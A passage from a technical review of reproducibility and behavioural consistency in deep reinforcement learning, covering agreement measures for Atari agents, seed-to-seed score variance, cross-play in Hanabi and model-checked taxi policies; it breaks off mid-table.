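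This raises doubts about the highest values in the Space Invaders table, which belong to the same two algorithms. VQN's 0.937 doesn't match any fixed split, so at least one agent must have changed its action between states. The average could arise if all ten agents agreed in 55% of the altered states and one chose a different action in the rest. The agents might have learned the same good responses, or they might have fired almost all the time. Telling which would require more than the averages, such as a baseline built from how often the agents chose each action.

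### When altering the game increases agreement

DQN's results in Space Invaders after 10 million frames fit the expectation that agents agree less in unfamiliar states. The interventions lowered R by an average of 0.107, from 0.465 in the unaltered states to 0.358. After correction for chance, the agents' agreement was slight in the unaltered states (0.18) and almost zero when something on the screen changed (0.01).

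In Amidar, by contrast, the interventions raised DQN's R by an average of 0.251, a third of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. The agents therefore acted more alike in the altered states than in states from normal play.

One possible reason is that an intervention removes whatever the agents disagreed about, such as an enemy that some would avoid and others would try to pass. Another is that an unfamiliar picture pushes the networks towards the same action, much as the untrained networks all chose the same default. The agents would be responding sensibly in the first case and failing in the same way in the second. A list of the actions they chose would help to tell these cases apart, since finding the same button in most of the altered states would make the second explanation more likely.

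The interventions made DQN agents more consistent in Amidar but less consistent in Space Invaders. A developer who tested DQN only in Amidar might conclude that unfamiliar states don't reduce consistency, which would be wrong for Space Invaders.

### Whether good players act alike

Avery and colleagues conclude that high performance does not imply high interventional robustness. They support this with a table that compares performance with robustness, and with graphs of performance during training. One pipeline whose agents play well but choose different actions is enough to prove the point. In Space Invaders, DDQN, A2C, DQN and PPO are all candidates because their corrected values are 0.11 or less. The paper gives no numerical scores in its text, so how convincing each example is depends on what a reader counts as good play in the graphs. Training also stopped at 10 million frames. Agents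 that play well for that stage may still have much to learn, and the experiment can't show whether they would agree more after 200 million.

Agents can act alike without playing well. At 50,000 frames, the DQN agents agreed almost perfectly because they were all repeating a default action.

Better-performing algorithms might still tend to produce more consistent agents, even if some good players act differently. In Space Invaders, R rises from DQN to DDQN, C51 and then Rainbow, which Hessel and colleagues designed to improve on the other three. But the two simplest algorithms have the highest values of all, so the pattern doesn't hold across the whole table.

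Avery and colleagues don't report a correlation coefficient for score and R, and eight algorithms would be too few to estimate one precisely. If the measured correlation in one game were 0, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.7 to 0.7, which is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. Pooling the three games would give 24 points, but these would not be independent because the same eight algorithms appear in each game.

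The paper also gives no confidence intervals for R, and the large number of altered states can make R look more precise than it is, because they all involve the same ten agents. Suppose again that each agent in Space Invaders picks a button at random and presses it forever. All 2,640 altered states then show the same split, so they contain no more information than one state. Across new groups of ten such agents, R would vary with a standard deviation of 0.07. If the agents instead made a new random choice in every state, the standard deviation would be only about 0.001.

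Real agents are likely to fall between these extremes, because their habits persist from state to state but they also respond to the screen. The values for DDQN, A2C, DQN and PPO range from 0.324 to 0.423, and their order might therefore change with another ten agents from each pipeline. The gap of about 0.6 between PPO and VQN is much harder to attribute to an unusual group of agents.

One failed training run can also distort the result. Toybox's creators trained ten agents on Breakout with an algorithm called ACKTR, and one agent averaged less than 2 points in every trial. If nine agents in such a group always agreed and the failed one always did something else, R would be 0.86 in every state. A reader might take this for slight variation among all ten agents, when nine of them acted identically. Avery and colleagues could check for this without new training by leaving out one agent at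 a time and recalculating the corrected R.

Avery and colleagues released their paper in September 2022 and have not revised it. No published replication of the experiment or later use of R has come to light. The phrase "interventional robustness" also has another meaning. *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (2021), for instance, uses it for how well a decision rule holds up when the process that generates its data changes. Hussing and colleagues study whether separate training runs produce similar behaviour, but they don't mention R in their review of related work. Their experiments can't serve as a replication either, because they use simulated robots whose actions vary continuously, while R as Avery and colleagues calculate it requires a fixed list of actions to count.

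## Studies that compare scores across training runs

Most research on differences between training runs compares the agents' scores rather than their actions. Two greedy agents that get different scores in the same deterministic game must have acted differently, but agents can also act differently and get the same score.

### How five runs can mislead

In 2017, researchers usually trained an algorithm a few times and published the average score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested whether such averages are reliable. They trained ten agents to make HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, run forwards. The runs used the same settings and the same algorithm, TRPO (a forerunner of PPO), and differed only in their random seeds. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages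 differed significantly (t-test, p = 0.0016). If the curves had been labelled as two different algorithms, a reader would have concluded that one was better.

Both groups came from the same pipeline, so the significant result was a false positive. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and the division with the largest gap in scores will look striking in almost any set of ten. The experiment therefore shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do. Many published results were open to this problem. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) notes that Henderson and colleagues used five seeds or fewer, as did every deep reinforcement learning paper they reviewed.

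With so few runs, even a large lead may be due to chance. On Walker2d, another simulated robot, ACKTR had an average return of 2,285, compared with 1,582 for the algorithm DDPG. This 44% lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.33). Henderson and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly resampling the existing runs and recalculating the result. The 95% interval for ACKTR's lead ran from −81% to 112%.

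Henderson and colleagues also found tasks in which the score was misleading about what the agent was doing. In Swimmer, a snake-like robot in simulated water can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, so a rising learning curve may look like progress at swimming when the agent has not learned to swim. PPO's average return on this task was 107, with a 95% interval of 101 to 118. The narrow interval shows that PPO's runs scored alike, but a return that low is no evidence that any of the agents could swim. In Hopper, a one-legged robot earns a bonus for every step it survives, and the DDPG agents did little more than survive until time ran out. They therefore recommend showing the learned policy in action alongside its returns.

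### What an average leaves out

Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, looked at whole distributions of scores. They trained ten agents with each of A2C, ACKTR and PPO on five Atari games, then had every agent play 100 games. In Breakout, the PPO agents' scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. The usual summary, a mean of 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2, makes the results look far more precise. If they calculated that error over all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of individual scores was about 100 points.

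In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, the A2C agents had a mean score of 2,425, but few games ended near it. The scores formed one cluster below the mean and another above it, and each agent produced both, so the same agent sometimes did well and sometimes badly. The scores in Space Invaders also had two peaks, but only when Clary and colleagues pooled all ten agents, which means that some training runs had produced better agents than others. A developer could therefore get a better Space Invaders player by choosing a different run, but every A2C run in Q\*bert produced an inconsistent player.

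Choosing the best run introduces its own bias. Suppose ten Breakout agents are equally good, and each agent's scores have a standard deviation of 100 points from game to game. If each plays one game and the developer keeps the top scorer, the winning score will overstate that agent's true mean by roughly 150 points on average. If each plays 100 games and the developer compares their mean scores, the bias falls to about 15 points. Clary and colleagues warn that choosing by the highest score also favours erratic agents over good ones.

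In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) proposed a summary that is less affected by extreme scores. They average the middle half of the scores, which gives the *interquartile mean*, and report it with a bootstrapped confidence interval. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), several widely cited improvements on the Atari 100k benchmark vanished or reversed when Agarwal and colleagues accounted for uncertainty. The survey adds that comparing only the averages of five runs makes a useless change look beneficial about half the time. This is expected, because if the old and new versions are equally good, either is equally likely to score higher.

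These tools help researchers decide which algorithm has the higher average score. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) point out in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they don't describe how much the runs differ. Training 100 agents instead of 25 halves the standard error of the mean, but the agents vary as much as before. The interquartile mean also ignores the worst quarter of the runs, and those runs may be what worries a developer who plans to train one agent and use it.

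Tanaka and Mahmood trained 100 agents with PPO and another 100 with SAC, a standard algorithm for robot control, on each of 59 simulated tasks. Only about 32% of the score distributions were compatible with a bell curve under a statistical test. Many of the others were lopsided or had two peaks. On a task of swinging a pendulum upright, about 30% of the PPO runs failed and scored near 0. A band of one standard deviation on either side of the mean, which many papers use to show variation, did not include these failures.

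An alternative measure of variation across training runs is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentile scores, divided by the range of possible scores. On a task scored from 0 to 1,000, if the 5th percentile is 200 and the 95th is 900, the measure is 70%. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs many runs. With only five, the 5th percentile is close to the worst run's score.

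For their main results, Tanaka and Mahmood defined a run's performance as its average return over all of training, so two runs that end with identical policies can get different results if one learned faster. To remove most of this effect, they also calculated the spread over only the last 100,000 steps. On average, it was slightly larger than the spread over all of training for both PPO and SAC.

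### Variation between runs and between episodes

Clary and colleagues' two-peaked distributions show why it matters whether scores vary between agents or between games played by the same agent. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) accordingly proposes separate measures for reliability during training and for the reliability of a fixed policy afterwards. These measures cover both variability and risk, meaning how bad the worst results are.

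The two kinds of variation add up in a simple way. If agent i has an average score μ_i and its scores have a variance of σ_i², and all agents play equally often, then

total variance = variance of the μ_i + average of the σ_i².

The variance of the agents' mean scores μ_i reflects differences between training runs, while the score variances σ_i² reflect chance within each agent's games. The Jensen-Shannon divergence used in R splits uncertainty about the next action in the same way.

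Researchers can only estimate each μ_i, and the estimate also depends on luck in the games played. If scores vary by 100 points from game to game, identical agents will appear to differ by about 100 points when each plays one game, and by about 10 points when each plays 100 games. Researchers who test each agent in only a few games can therefore mistake luck for a difference between training runs.

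Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, concentrate on the variation within one policy. They ask the reader to imagine two robots that cook breakfast and have the same average return. One makes a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs on the other days, while its rival makes a decent breakfast every morning. Most people would prefer the dependable robot, but the average return gives no reason to choose it. Flageat and colleagues therefore rate a policy by

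average return − α × spread,

where the spread is the median distance between an episode's return and the policy's median return. The user chooses α according to how much consistency matters.

They tested this on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with 256 episodes per policy and ten seeds per algorithm. When they added noise to the robot's actions, SAC had an average return of 6,752 and a spread of 119. Evolution strategies, a method that improves a policy by trying random changes to its weights, had a return of 4,349 and a spread of 0.87. By these figures, evolution strategies are the better choice once α exceeds about 20. Without the added noise, the spreads were 1.70 for SAC and 0.31 for evolution strategies, and α would have to exceed roughly 1,400. Few users would give up that much return for so small a gain in consistency, so whether SAC's larger spread matters depends heavily on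 the noise in the environment.

A policy can behave consistently from one episode to the next and still differ from every other policy produced by the same training pipeline. For example, ten breakfast robots might each cook the same dish every morning, with one always making omelettes and another always making porridge. Because episodes with similar returns can look quite different, Flageat and colleagues also compared behaviour directly. They recorded how long each of their robot's feet touched the ground, but this too compares a policy only with itself.

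### Releasing one source of chance at a time

A random seed often controls several kinds of chance at once, so changing the seed doesn't show which of them matters. Nagarajan and colleagues separated them with their deterministic version of DQN. They trained six groups of five agents on Breakout, each for 20 million steps. In one group, every source of chance was fixed. In each of the other five, they let a single source vary:

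- the rounding of calculations on the graphics processor
- the game, which repeated the agent's previous action 25% of the time instead of carrying out its new choice
- exploratory actions
- initial weights
- the choice of past experience for each update, known as the *minibatch*.

The test was designed so that only the trained networks could cause a difference in score. Each agent played 100 games with a greedy policy. Because the game was deterministic, a greedy agent would play it the same way every time, so each game opened with a different fixed sequence of 55 to 95 actions before the agent took over. All agents faced the same 100 openings. The exception was the group with the unpredictable game, which trained and played under different conditions, so its scores are not comparable with the rest.

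The table gives the results at the end of training. The last column is based on each run's best average score in any of the tests, which took place every 250,000 steps.

| Source left free | Average final score | Standard deviation | As a share of the average | Standard deviation of best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Processor rounding | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% | 8.8 |
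| Game | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% | 8.7 |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% | 17.0 |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% | 31.0 |
| Minibatches | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% | 33.0 |

The most surprising result is for processor rounding. These five agents started with the same weights and took the same exploratory actions in the same deterministic game. The rounding errors were so small that the agents' experience stayed identical for tens of thousands of steps, but their final scores had a standard deviation of 15.7 points.

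The variation in the rows can't be added up to explain the total, because every source has the same effect: an initial difference between runs leads to further differences. The sources differ mainly in how early the first difference appears and how large it is. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the large spread among runs with different initial weights to the agents being different from the start.

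Five runs are too few to rank the sources with confidence. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for a standard deviation measured from five runs extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value. That gives 28 to 136 points for initial weights and 13 to 62 for exploratory actions, so the intervals overlap widely. Nagarajan and colleagues found no significant difference between these two groups, and found one between initial weights and processor rounding only at the 10% level. Testing all ten pairs of the five sources at that level would produce about one false positive on average, even if the sources had equal effects.

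The ranking also depends on whether a researcher reports the final or best score from each run. Minibatches caused the smallest standard deviation of any source in final scores, but the largest in best scores, because one agent briefly scored over 200. Even the deterministic agent's score from a single opening could rise or fall sharply between consecutive tests, although its average over all 100 openings generally improved.

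In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on seven control tasks with 30 seeds each. They compared three rules for choosing which policy to keep: the last one, the one with the best recent scores during training, or the one that does best in separate test episodes. Choosing by separate tests gave a better policy than either of the other rules in about 66% of comparisons, with testing equal to about 20% of the training interaction. The advantage of testing was larger when performance had fallen further from its peak. Keeping the last policy usually did little harm, but the rule still affects which agent a developer ends up with, so it is part of the training pipeline and anyone measuring R should keep it constant.

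Some of the variation between runs is avoidable. Bjorck and colleagues (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, studied agents that learn to control simulated robots from images. They traced much of the variation to a few runs that went badly early in training, and concluded that neither initial weights nor early exploration caused these failures. One cause was numerical instability in the network, which they reduced by rescaling the output of the second-to-last layer to a fixed length. Their finding about initial weights seems to conflict with the Breakout results, but the algorithms and tasks were different, and the Breakout estimate is based on five agents.

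Tanaka and Mahmood tested the same remedy with 100 runs per task. It narrowed the spread of PPO's scores, especially when combined with another form of normalisation, but SAC's spread generally stayed the same or grew. They left all other settings at their defaults, so SAC might still benefit after retuning. They also checked the median score, because a change that made every run fail would narrow the spread too.

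### Whether better scores come with less variation

Evidence is mixed on whether pipelines with higher scores vary less between runs, as they should if skill made agents alike. Tanaka and Mahmood trained 100 DQN agents and 100 Rainbow agents on each of five Atari games. Averaged over the games, Rainbow's median score was 57% of the way up the scale and DQN's was 23%. Even Rainbow's 5th percentile, at 49%, was well above DQN's 95th, at 28%. Yet the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles was similar, at 14% of the scale for Rainbow and 17% for DQN.

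Whether Rainbow is more consistent than DQN depends on how spread is measured. Relative to the median score, Rainbow's spread was about 25%, compared with 75% for DQN. In the Atari experiment on R, Rainbow agents agreed much more often than DQN agents in Space Invaders. This is compatible with the score results because the games and the length of training were different, and because agents can choose similar actions in sampled states yet get different scores.

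On robot tasks, scores varied least for TD-MPC, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. Its spread averaged 12% of the scale, compared with 20% for SAC and 29% for PPO, and it scored higher than both. Its successor, TD-MPC2, had a slightly higher median score but a wider spread of 18%. Tanaka and Mahmood calculated these spreads on 21 of 48 tasks. They excluded tasks where even the good runs of at least one algorithm scored poorly, because runs that all fail look consistent.

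Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rates*, found that more successful training settings can give results that vary either more or less between seeds. They studied offline goal-reaching, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings how to reach goals, such as walking through a maze or moving a cube with a robot arm. They tried 64 combinations of settings for each of four algorithms, with five seeds per combination. For two of the algorithms, CRL and QRL, the more successful combinations often varied more between seeds. For a third, GCIVL, the more successful combinations varied less on a medium-sized maze and on Scene, a task that involves handling several objects.

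Part of this contrast may arise because success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. Agents that always fail or always succeed show no variation, so there is most room for variation in between. If agents have a true success rate of p and each attempts n episodes, luck alone gives their measured rates a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which is greatest when p is 50%. An improvement from 5% to 25% therefore tends to increase the variation, while one from 60% to 90% tends to reduce it. On the two robot-arm tasks, no combination for CRL or QRL succeeded more than 28% of the time. GCIVL's best combinations reached 74% on the medium maze and 73% on Scene.

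The variation was small in all these tasks, with a typical standard deviation of about 3 to 8 percentage points, but the experiment's design probably made it smaller than it would be between independent runs. Töpperwien and colleagues divided training into four phases and started every run in a new phase from the same partly trained network. In the last phase, the five seeds of a combination differed only in their minibatches and in the goals the algorithm assigned to the recorded steps. The recordings were also fixed, so an agent's early actions could not change the data it learned from later.

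### One agent in altered states

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) changed the game a trained agent was playing, whereas the studies above mostly tested agents in conditions like those of their training. They used an editable version of Amidar, in which the player earns a reward for each segment of path it walks for the first time. In one test, they marked a single segment as already walked before the game began. This left the agent no further from finishing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

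Witty and colleagues distinguish three kinds of states. *On-policy* states are those the agent reaches through its own play, *off-policy* states are those it could reach but normally doesn't, and *unreachable* states are valid positions that no sequence of moves from the usual start can produce. The board with one segment already filled in at the start is an unreachable state. An agent can't have memorised what to do there, so it has to apply what it learned elsewhere.

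They also added segments, removed or shifted enemies, and moved the player's starting position. The agent did worst when they filled in one to four segments or moved the starting position. It mostly stood still and often lost without completing any segments. Agents trained from the start on these two versions earned 77% of the normal reward with filled segments and 90% with random starting positions, so these changes did not make the game much harder. But an agent trained with enemies removed earned only 14%, so a low reward in that version is weak evidence of poor generalisation.

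The network also overestimated the reward it would collect in off-policy and unreachable states, which suggests that its estimates would not have revealed the problem. An agent whose training was varied by starting each game with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much reward in the altered games, though it still had trouble with some of them.

These results lend some support to the idea that altering Amidar made DQN agents agree more in the experiment on R because unfamiliar boards made them all fail in the same way. They don't establish it, because the agents that Witty and colleagues tested had trained for much longer and used a more advanced version of DQN.

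Avery et al. gave ten agents the same set of altered states, combining two earlier designs. Witty et al. had altered the state without comparing repeated runs of one pipeline, while Henderson et al., Clary et al. and Nagarajan et al. had compared runs without altering the state after training. The combined design can show whether separately trained agents share a weakness, which neither earlier design could show alone. Suppose ten Amidar agents all play well on the normal board, but each freezes when one particular segment is filled in. If the segment is the same for all ten, a developer can find the fault by testing one agent, and the finding will probably still apply after retraining. If the segment differs between agents, the developer has to search again after every retraining.

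A researcher could let all ten agents play on from each altered state and record their scores as well as their first moves, to see how much such differences affect performance.

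## Other ways to compare the behaviour of separately trained agents

R is one of several measures of how similarly agents act. Most of the others also compare actions state by state, but use different formulas and average over different states. Cross-play instead measures the joint score that agents from separate training runs get when they play a cooperative game together.

### Comparing agents two at a time

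McKee, Leibo and colleagues introduced *expected action variation* in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. For agents i and j in state s, they calculate the total variation distance between the two sets of action probabilities,

TV = ½ Σ |πi(a|s) − πj(a|s)|,

where πi(a|s) is the probability that agent i takes action a, and the sum runs over all actions. Expected action variation is the average of this distance over all pairs of agents and all sampled states. It is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if no two agents ever choose the same action. (The published pseudocode leaves out the ½, without which the maximum would be 2.)

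The states come from the agents' own games. To compare several groups of agents, McKee and colleagues had every group play a number of episodes, picked random states from each, and tested all groups on the combined pool.

They describe the measure as the probability that two randomly chosen agents select different actions. This is correct for greedy policies, but two agents that both choose evenly among six actions will select different actions five times out of six, even though the distance between their policies is 0. Sampling error also affects the measure if a researcher estimates the probabilities from observed actions. With 30 draws per agent, those two identical policies would appear about 0.23 apart.

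In HarvestPatch, a game in which six players gather apples that regrow, expected action variation was 0.20 in groups of two agents and 0.49 in groups of eight. Behaviour therefore varied much more in the larger groups, while average reward was about the same (190.5 and 184.2, not a significant difference). But the members of a group learned by playing with one another, so these values don't show how much agents from separate training runs would differ.

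*Pairwise action agreement* is simpler. It is the share of states in which two agents take the same action, averaged over all pairs. A researcher can calculate it on any fixed set of states, such as a held-out dataset that none of the agents trained on. If n_a of N agents choose action a, the agreement in that state is

Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

For greedy agents, pairwise agreement equals 1 minus the expected action variation on the same states. Agents that choose evenly among k actions agree 1/k of the time on average, however many agents there are. This makes pairwise agreement easier than R to compare between studies with different numbers of agents.

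The two measures can also rank the same groups of agents differently. A 5–5 split has an R of 0.70 and an agreement of 0.44, while a 7–1–1–1 split has an R of 0.59 and an agreement of 0.47. R is higher for the first split because the agents use only two actions. Pairwise agreement is slightly higher for the second because seven of the ten agents choose the same action.

### Averaging over the states that agents reach

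Hussing and colleagues define the behavioural consistency of an algorithm as

V = E over pairs of runs [ E over states s from μ [ D(πi(·|s), πj(·|s)) ] ],

where E stands for an average, D is any measure of how far two action distributions differ, and μ is the mix of states that the algorithm's trained policies visit. Despite the name, a lower V means more consistent behaviour. If D is the total variation distance and the states are the same, V equals expected action variation.

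The main difference is that McKee and colleagues tested all groups on one pool of states, whereas μ depends on the algorithm. An algorithm whose agents all stay in an easy part of the task can therefore get a better V than one whose agents reach harder parts. μ also includes states that only some of the agents reach. If five robots learn to hop and five learn to run, V partly depends on what the runners would do in the middle of a hop.

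In their experiments, Hussing and colleagues use the KL divergence for D. The divergence from policy P to policy Q is Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)), and they average the values for the two directions. This works badly for greedy policies, because the divergence is infinite whenever one agent takes an action that another never takes. For nearly greedy policies, the divergence depends heavily on very small probabilities. Suppose five agents fire with probability 0.99 and otherwise move left, while five do the reverse. The average over all pairs is 2.5. Raising 0.99 to 0.999 increases the average to 3.8, although the agents' behaviour barely changes.

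Hussing and colleagues avoid infinite values because their simulated robots choose continuous actions from bell curves. If two curves have the same standard deviation σ and their centres are a distance m apart, the divergence is m²/(2σ²). Doubling σ divides the divergence by four even if the centres don't move, so an algorithm can improve its score just by making every policy more random. To check for this, they also ran the trained policies for 100 steps at a time and measured the distance between the agents' actions at each step.

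### One example under every measure

The table shows the measures for two groups of ten Space Invaders agents in a single state. In the first group, five greedy agents fire and five move left. In the second, all ten agents have the same policy, which gives each of the six actions equal probability.

| Measure | Value for full agreement | 5–5 split | Identical random policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| R from one action per agent | 1 | 0.70 | 0.35 on average |
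| Pairwise agreement from one action per agent | 1 | 0.44 | 0.17 on average |
| R from full action probabilities | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Expected action variation | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Behavioural consistency with KL divergence | 0 | infinite | 0 |

The split group scores as more consistent than the identical policies on measures based on single actions, but the identical policies score as perfectly consistent on measures based on full probabilities. This reversal occurs even when the formula is still R.

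### Cross-play

In a cooperative game, researchers can pair agents from separate training runs to see whether differences in their actions cause problems, which none of the previous measures shows. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) call this *cross-play* in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. The usual alternative is *self-play*, in which an agent plays with the partner it trained with, often a copy of itself.

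A game with ten levers shows how agents can score well with the partners they trained with but badly with agents from separate training runs. Two players each pick a lever without communicating, and they score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 point every time. But the lever they settle on varies between runs, so two agents from separate runs match only one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They could reliably score 0.9 by both picking the tenth lever, but self-play training teaches agents to avoid it because it is worth less.

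Hu and colleagues tested the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players score up to 25 points by building five stacks of cards in the right order, one for each colour. They can see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints. Each hint points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank, and the supply of hints is limited. Agents that train together can give hints a private meaning. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), a hint of "blue" tells the partner to play its leftmost card. A partner from another training run may interpret the same hint differently.

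Researchers tabulate the average score of every pairing to measure the effect. The self-play score is the mean of the diagonal, where each agent plays with its own partner, and the cross-play score is the mean of all other cells. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and had every pair play 10,000 games. The base algorithm was SAD, the best reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi at the time.

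| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player during training, so agents can't rely on a convention tied to one colour. Card prediction trains the network to predict whether each of the agent's cards is playable. The four self-play scores are within 0.16 points of one another, but the cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07, so a developer couldn't tell from the self-play scores alone which method produced compatible agents.

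The seed alone did not cause the whole gap, because each set of 12 agents used four network architectures with three seeds each. Hu and colleagues also tested a published self-play agent with partners that differed from it only in their seed. Although they had picked this agent for its high cross-play score, it scored 23.99 in self-play and 20.99 in cross-play.

A single agent can account for much of a low cross-play average. Removing the worst of the agents with card prediction raised their average cross-play score from 17.65 to 21.09, so that agent must have averaged only about half a point with the other 11. Its self-play score was close to the others', so ordinary tests would not have shown its developer that anything was wrong.

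Cross-play doesn't fully predict how well an agent will play with people. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club each play one game with the published self-play agent and one with their best Other-Play agent. The self-play agent averaged 9.15 points with people, less than half its cross-play score of 20.99. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75.

Agents that score higher with separately trained partners (cross-play) sometimes score lower with the partners they trained with (self-play). *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) compares Other-Play with a method that produces agents without conventions. In three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play. The agents without conventions scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play.

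Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether details of the training code add to the mismatch caused by the seed. They trained Other-Play agents on Yokai, another cooperative game, using 22 versions of the code that differed in details such as the network's depth and the learning-rate schedule, with eight seeds each. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played badly even in self-play. Among the rest, the average cross-play score was 4.89 for agents from the same version and 4.85 for agents from different versions. Changing the code therefore made little difference beyond that of changing the seed, at least for competent agents in this one game.

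Wolski and colleagues also found that cross-play scores tend to form several clusters, so few pairs may score near the average. They warn against treating all pairings as independent observations, because one weak agent lowers the score of every pair it joins. Pairwise measures of action are not independent either, since with ten agents, each agent appears in nine of the 45 pairs.

### Disagreements that may not matter

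Cross-play can't be used for Space Invaders because the game has only one player. A low R there might arise because agents differ in choices that hardly matter, or because they carry out the same strategy through different moves. Avery and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely but did not test it.

There is some evidence that agents agree less when the choice of action matters little. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) compared the actions of DQN-like agents trained with different seeds in Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout. It attributes their disagreement partly to small *action gaps*, meaning that the best action's Q-value was only slightly higher than the next one's. Rounding the Q-values raised agreement while returns stayed high, which suggests that many of the disagreements were between actions of nearly equal value.

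One way to allow for this is to weight each disagreement by its cost. If agent i would take action ai in state s and agent j would take aj, the cost by agent i's own estimates is

Qi(s, ai) − Qi(s, aj).

When one agent moves left and another fires in the same state, their disagreement can be measured by how much the first agent expects to lose by firing. If it rates moving left at 10.2 and firing at 10.1, the loss is only 0.1. If it rates firing at 2 because a shot is about to hit the cannon, the loss is 8.2. Averaging these losses over pairs of agents and states would give near-ties little weight. The losses would have to be rescaled before comparing games, since a point is worth more in some games than in others.

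This weighting relies on the agents' Q-values, which can be badly wrong in altered states, as Witty and colleagues found in Amidar. Q-values also assume that the agent returns to its usual policy after one action, so they reflect the lost reward from only a single departure. One step to the right may lose almost no reward in Space Invaders, but an agent that keeps stepping right ends up on the other side of the screen. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, point out that a slight difference in policy can have a huge effect on reward in a maze.

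A disagreement that costs the agent nothing can still cause trouble elsewhere, as with the software that signals a self-driving car's turns.

### Same strategy, different moves

To find out whether agents share a strategy, a researcher has to compare longer stretches of play. Liu and colleagues do this with the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

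ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) · (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s),

where P(s_t = s) is the probability of being in state s at time t and γ is the discount factor. In a game that lasts one move, comparing two occupancy measures amounts to comparing action probabilities in the starting state. In longer games, it also captures where the actions lead.

Calculating the occupancy measure exactly is impractical in a complex game. Two games of Space Invaders will rarely pass through the same states, so comparing states exactly would make even similar players seem to have little in common. A researcher could instead use a rougher summary, such as how long each agent spends behind each shelter and which columns of invaders it shoots first. If agents had a low R but similar summaries, that would support the idea that they follow the same strategy through different moves. The result would depend on the summary, however,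 because two agents that use the same shelters might still dodge differently.

Comparing behaviour moment by moment is stricter. Hussing and colleagues started three separately trained policies for a simulated running robot from the same position and tracked them for 25 steps. With standard training, one began with a small hop, another walked, and the third made a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump. These look like different ways of moving rather than small variations on one. But three runs on one task are only an illustration, and comparing robots at each instant can exaggerate differences, because two robots with the same stride look far apart if one starts half a step later.

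Results from Hanabi suggest that differences in moves can matter even when agents share a strategy. Two agents might use the same system of hints but with the meanings of red and blue swapped. They would play equally well with their own partners but fail with each other. Other-Play, which targets this kind of difference, raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. So even if Avery and colleagues are wrong and many Atari agents do follow the same strategy through different moves, those differences could still matter to anyone who has to respond to the moves.

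The evidence therefore supports part of the objection. Some disagreement over actions comes from near-ties and has little effect on reward, so a low R alone doesn't prove that agents have learned different strategies. But the Hanabi scores and the robots' gaits show that agents with high returns can also differ in ways that near-ties don't explain. No comparable test exists for the agents in the Atari experiment.

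### Identical behaviour that comes apart

Agents can also act identically in every familiar state and still differ elsewhere. Gross and colleagues trained 100 neural networks to imitate an optimal policy for a simulated taxi, which had to complete five passenger jobs without running out of fuel. The networks learned from the same examples and differed only in their random seeds.

Gross and colleagues compared the networks using a model checker, a program that works through every state the taxi can reach under a given policy. New passengers appear at random, so watching a few trips could not establish that two networks always act alike. The model checker showed that 82 of the networks behaved identically and were certain to complete all five jobs. The other 18 fell into nine groups with different behaviour, and none of these networks was certain to finish.

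The 82 networks still differed internally. Gross and colleagues ranked the ten features of the state, such as fuel and position, by how strongly a small change in each affected a network's output. Some networks were more sensitive to fuel than to the taxi's horizontal position, while for others the order was reversed. The researchers then gave five networks with different rankings more jobs than they had trained for. The table shows the probability of completing all the jobs.

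| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 |
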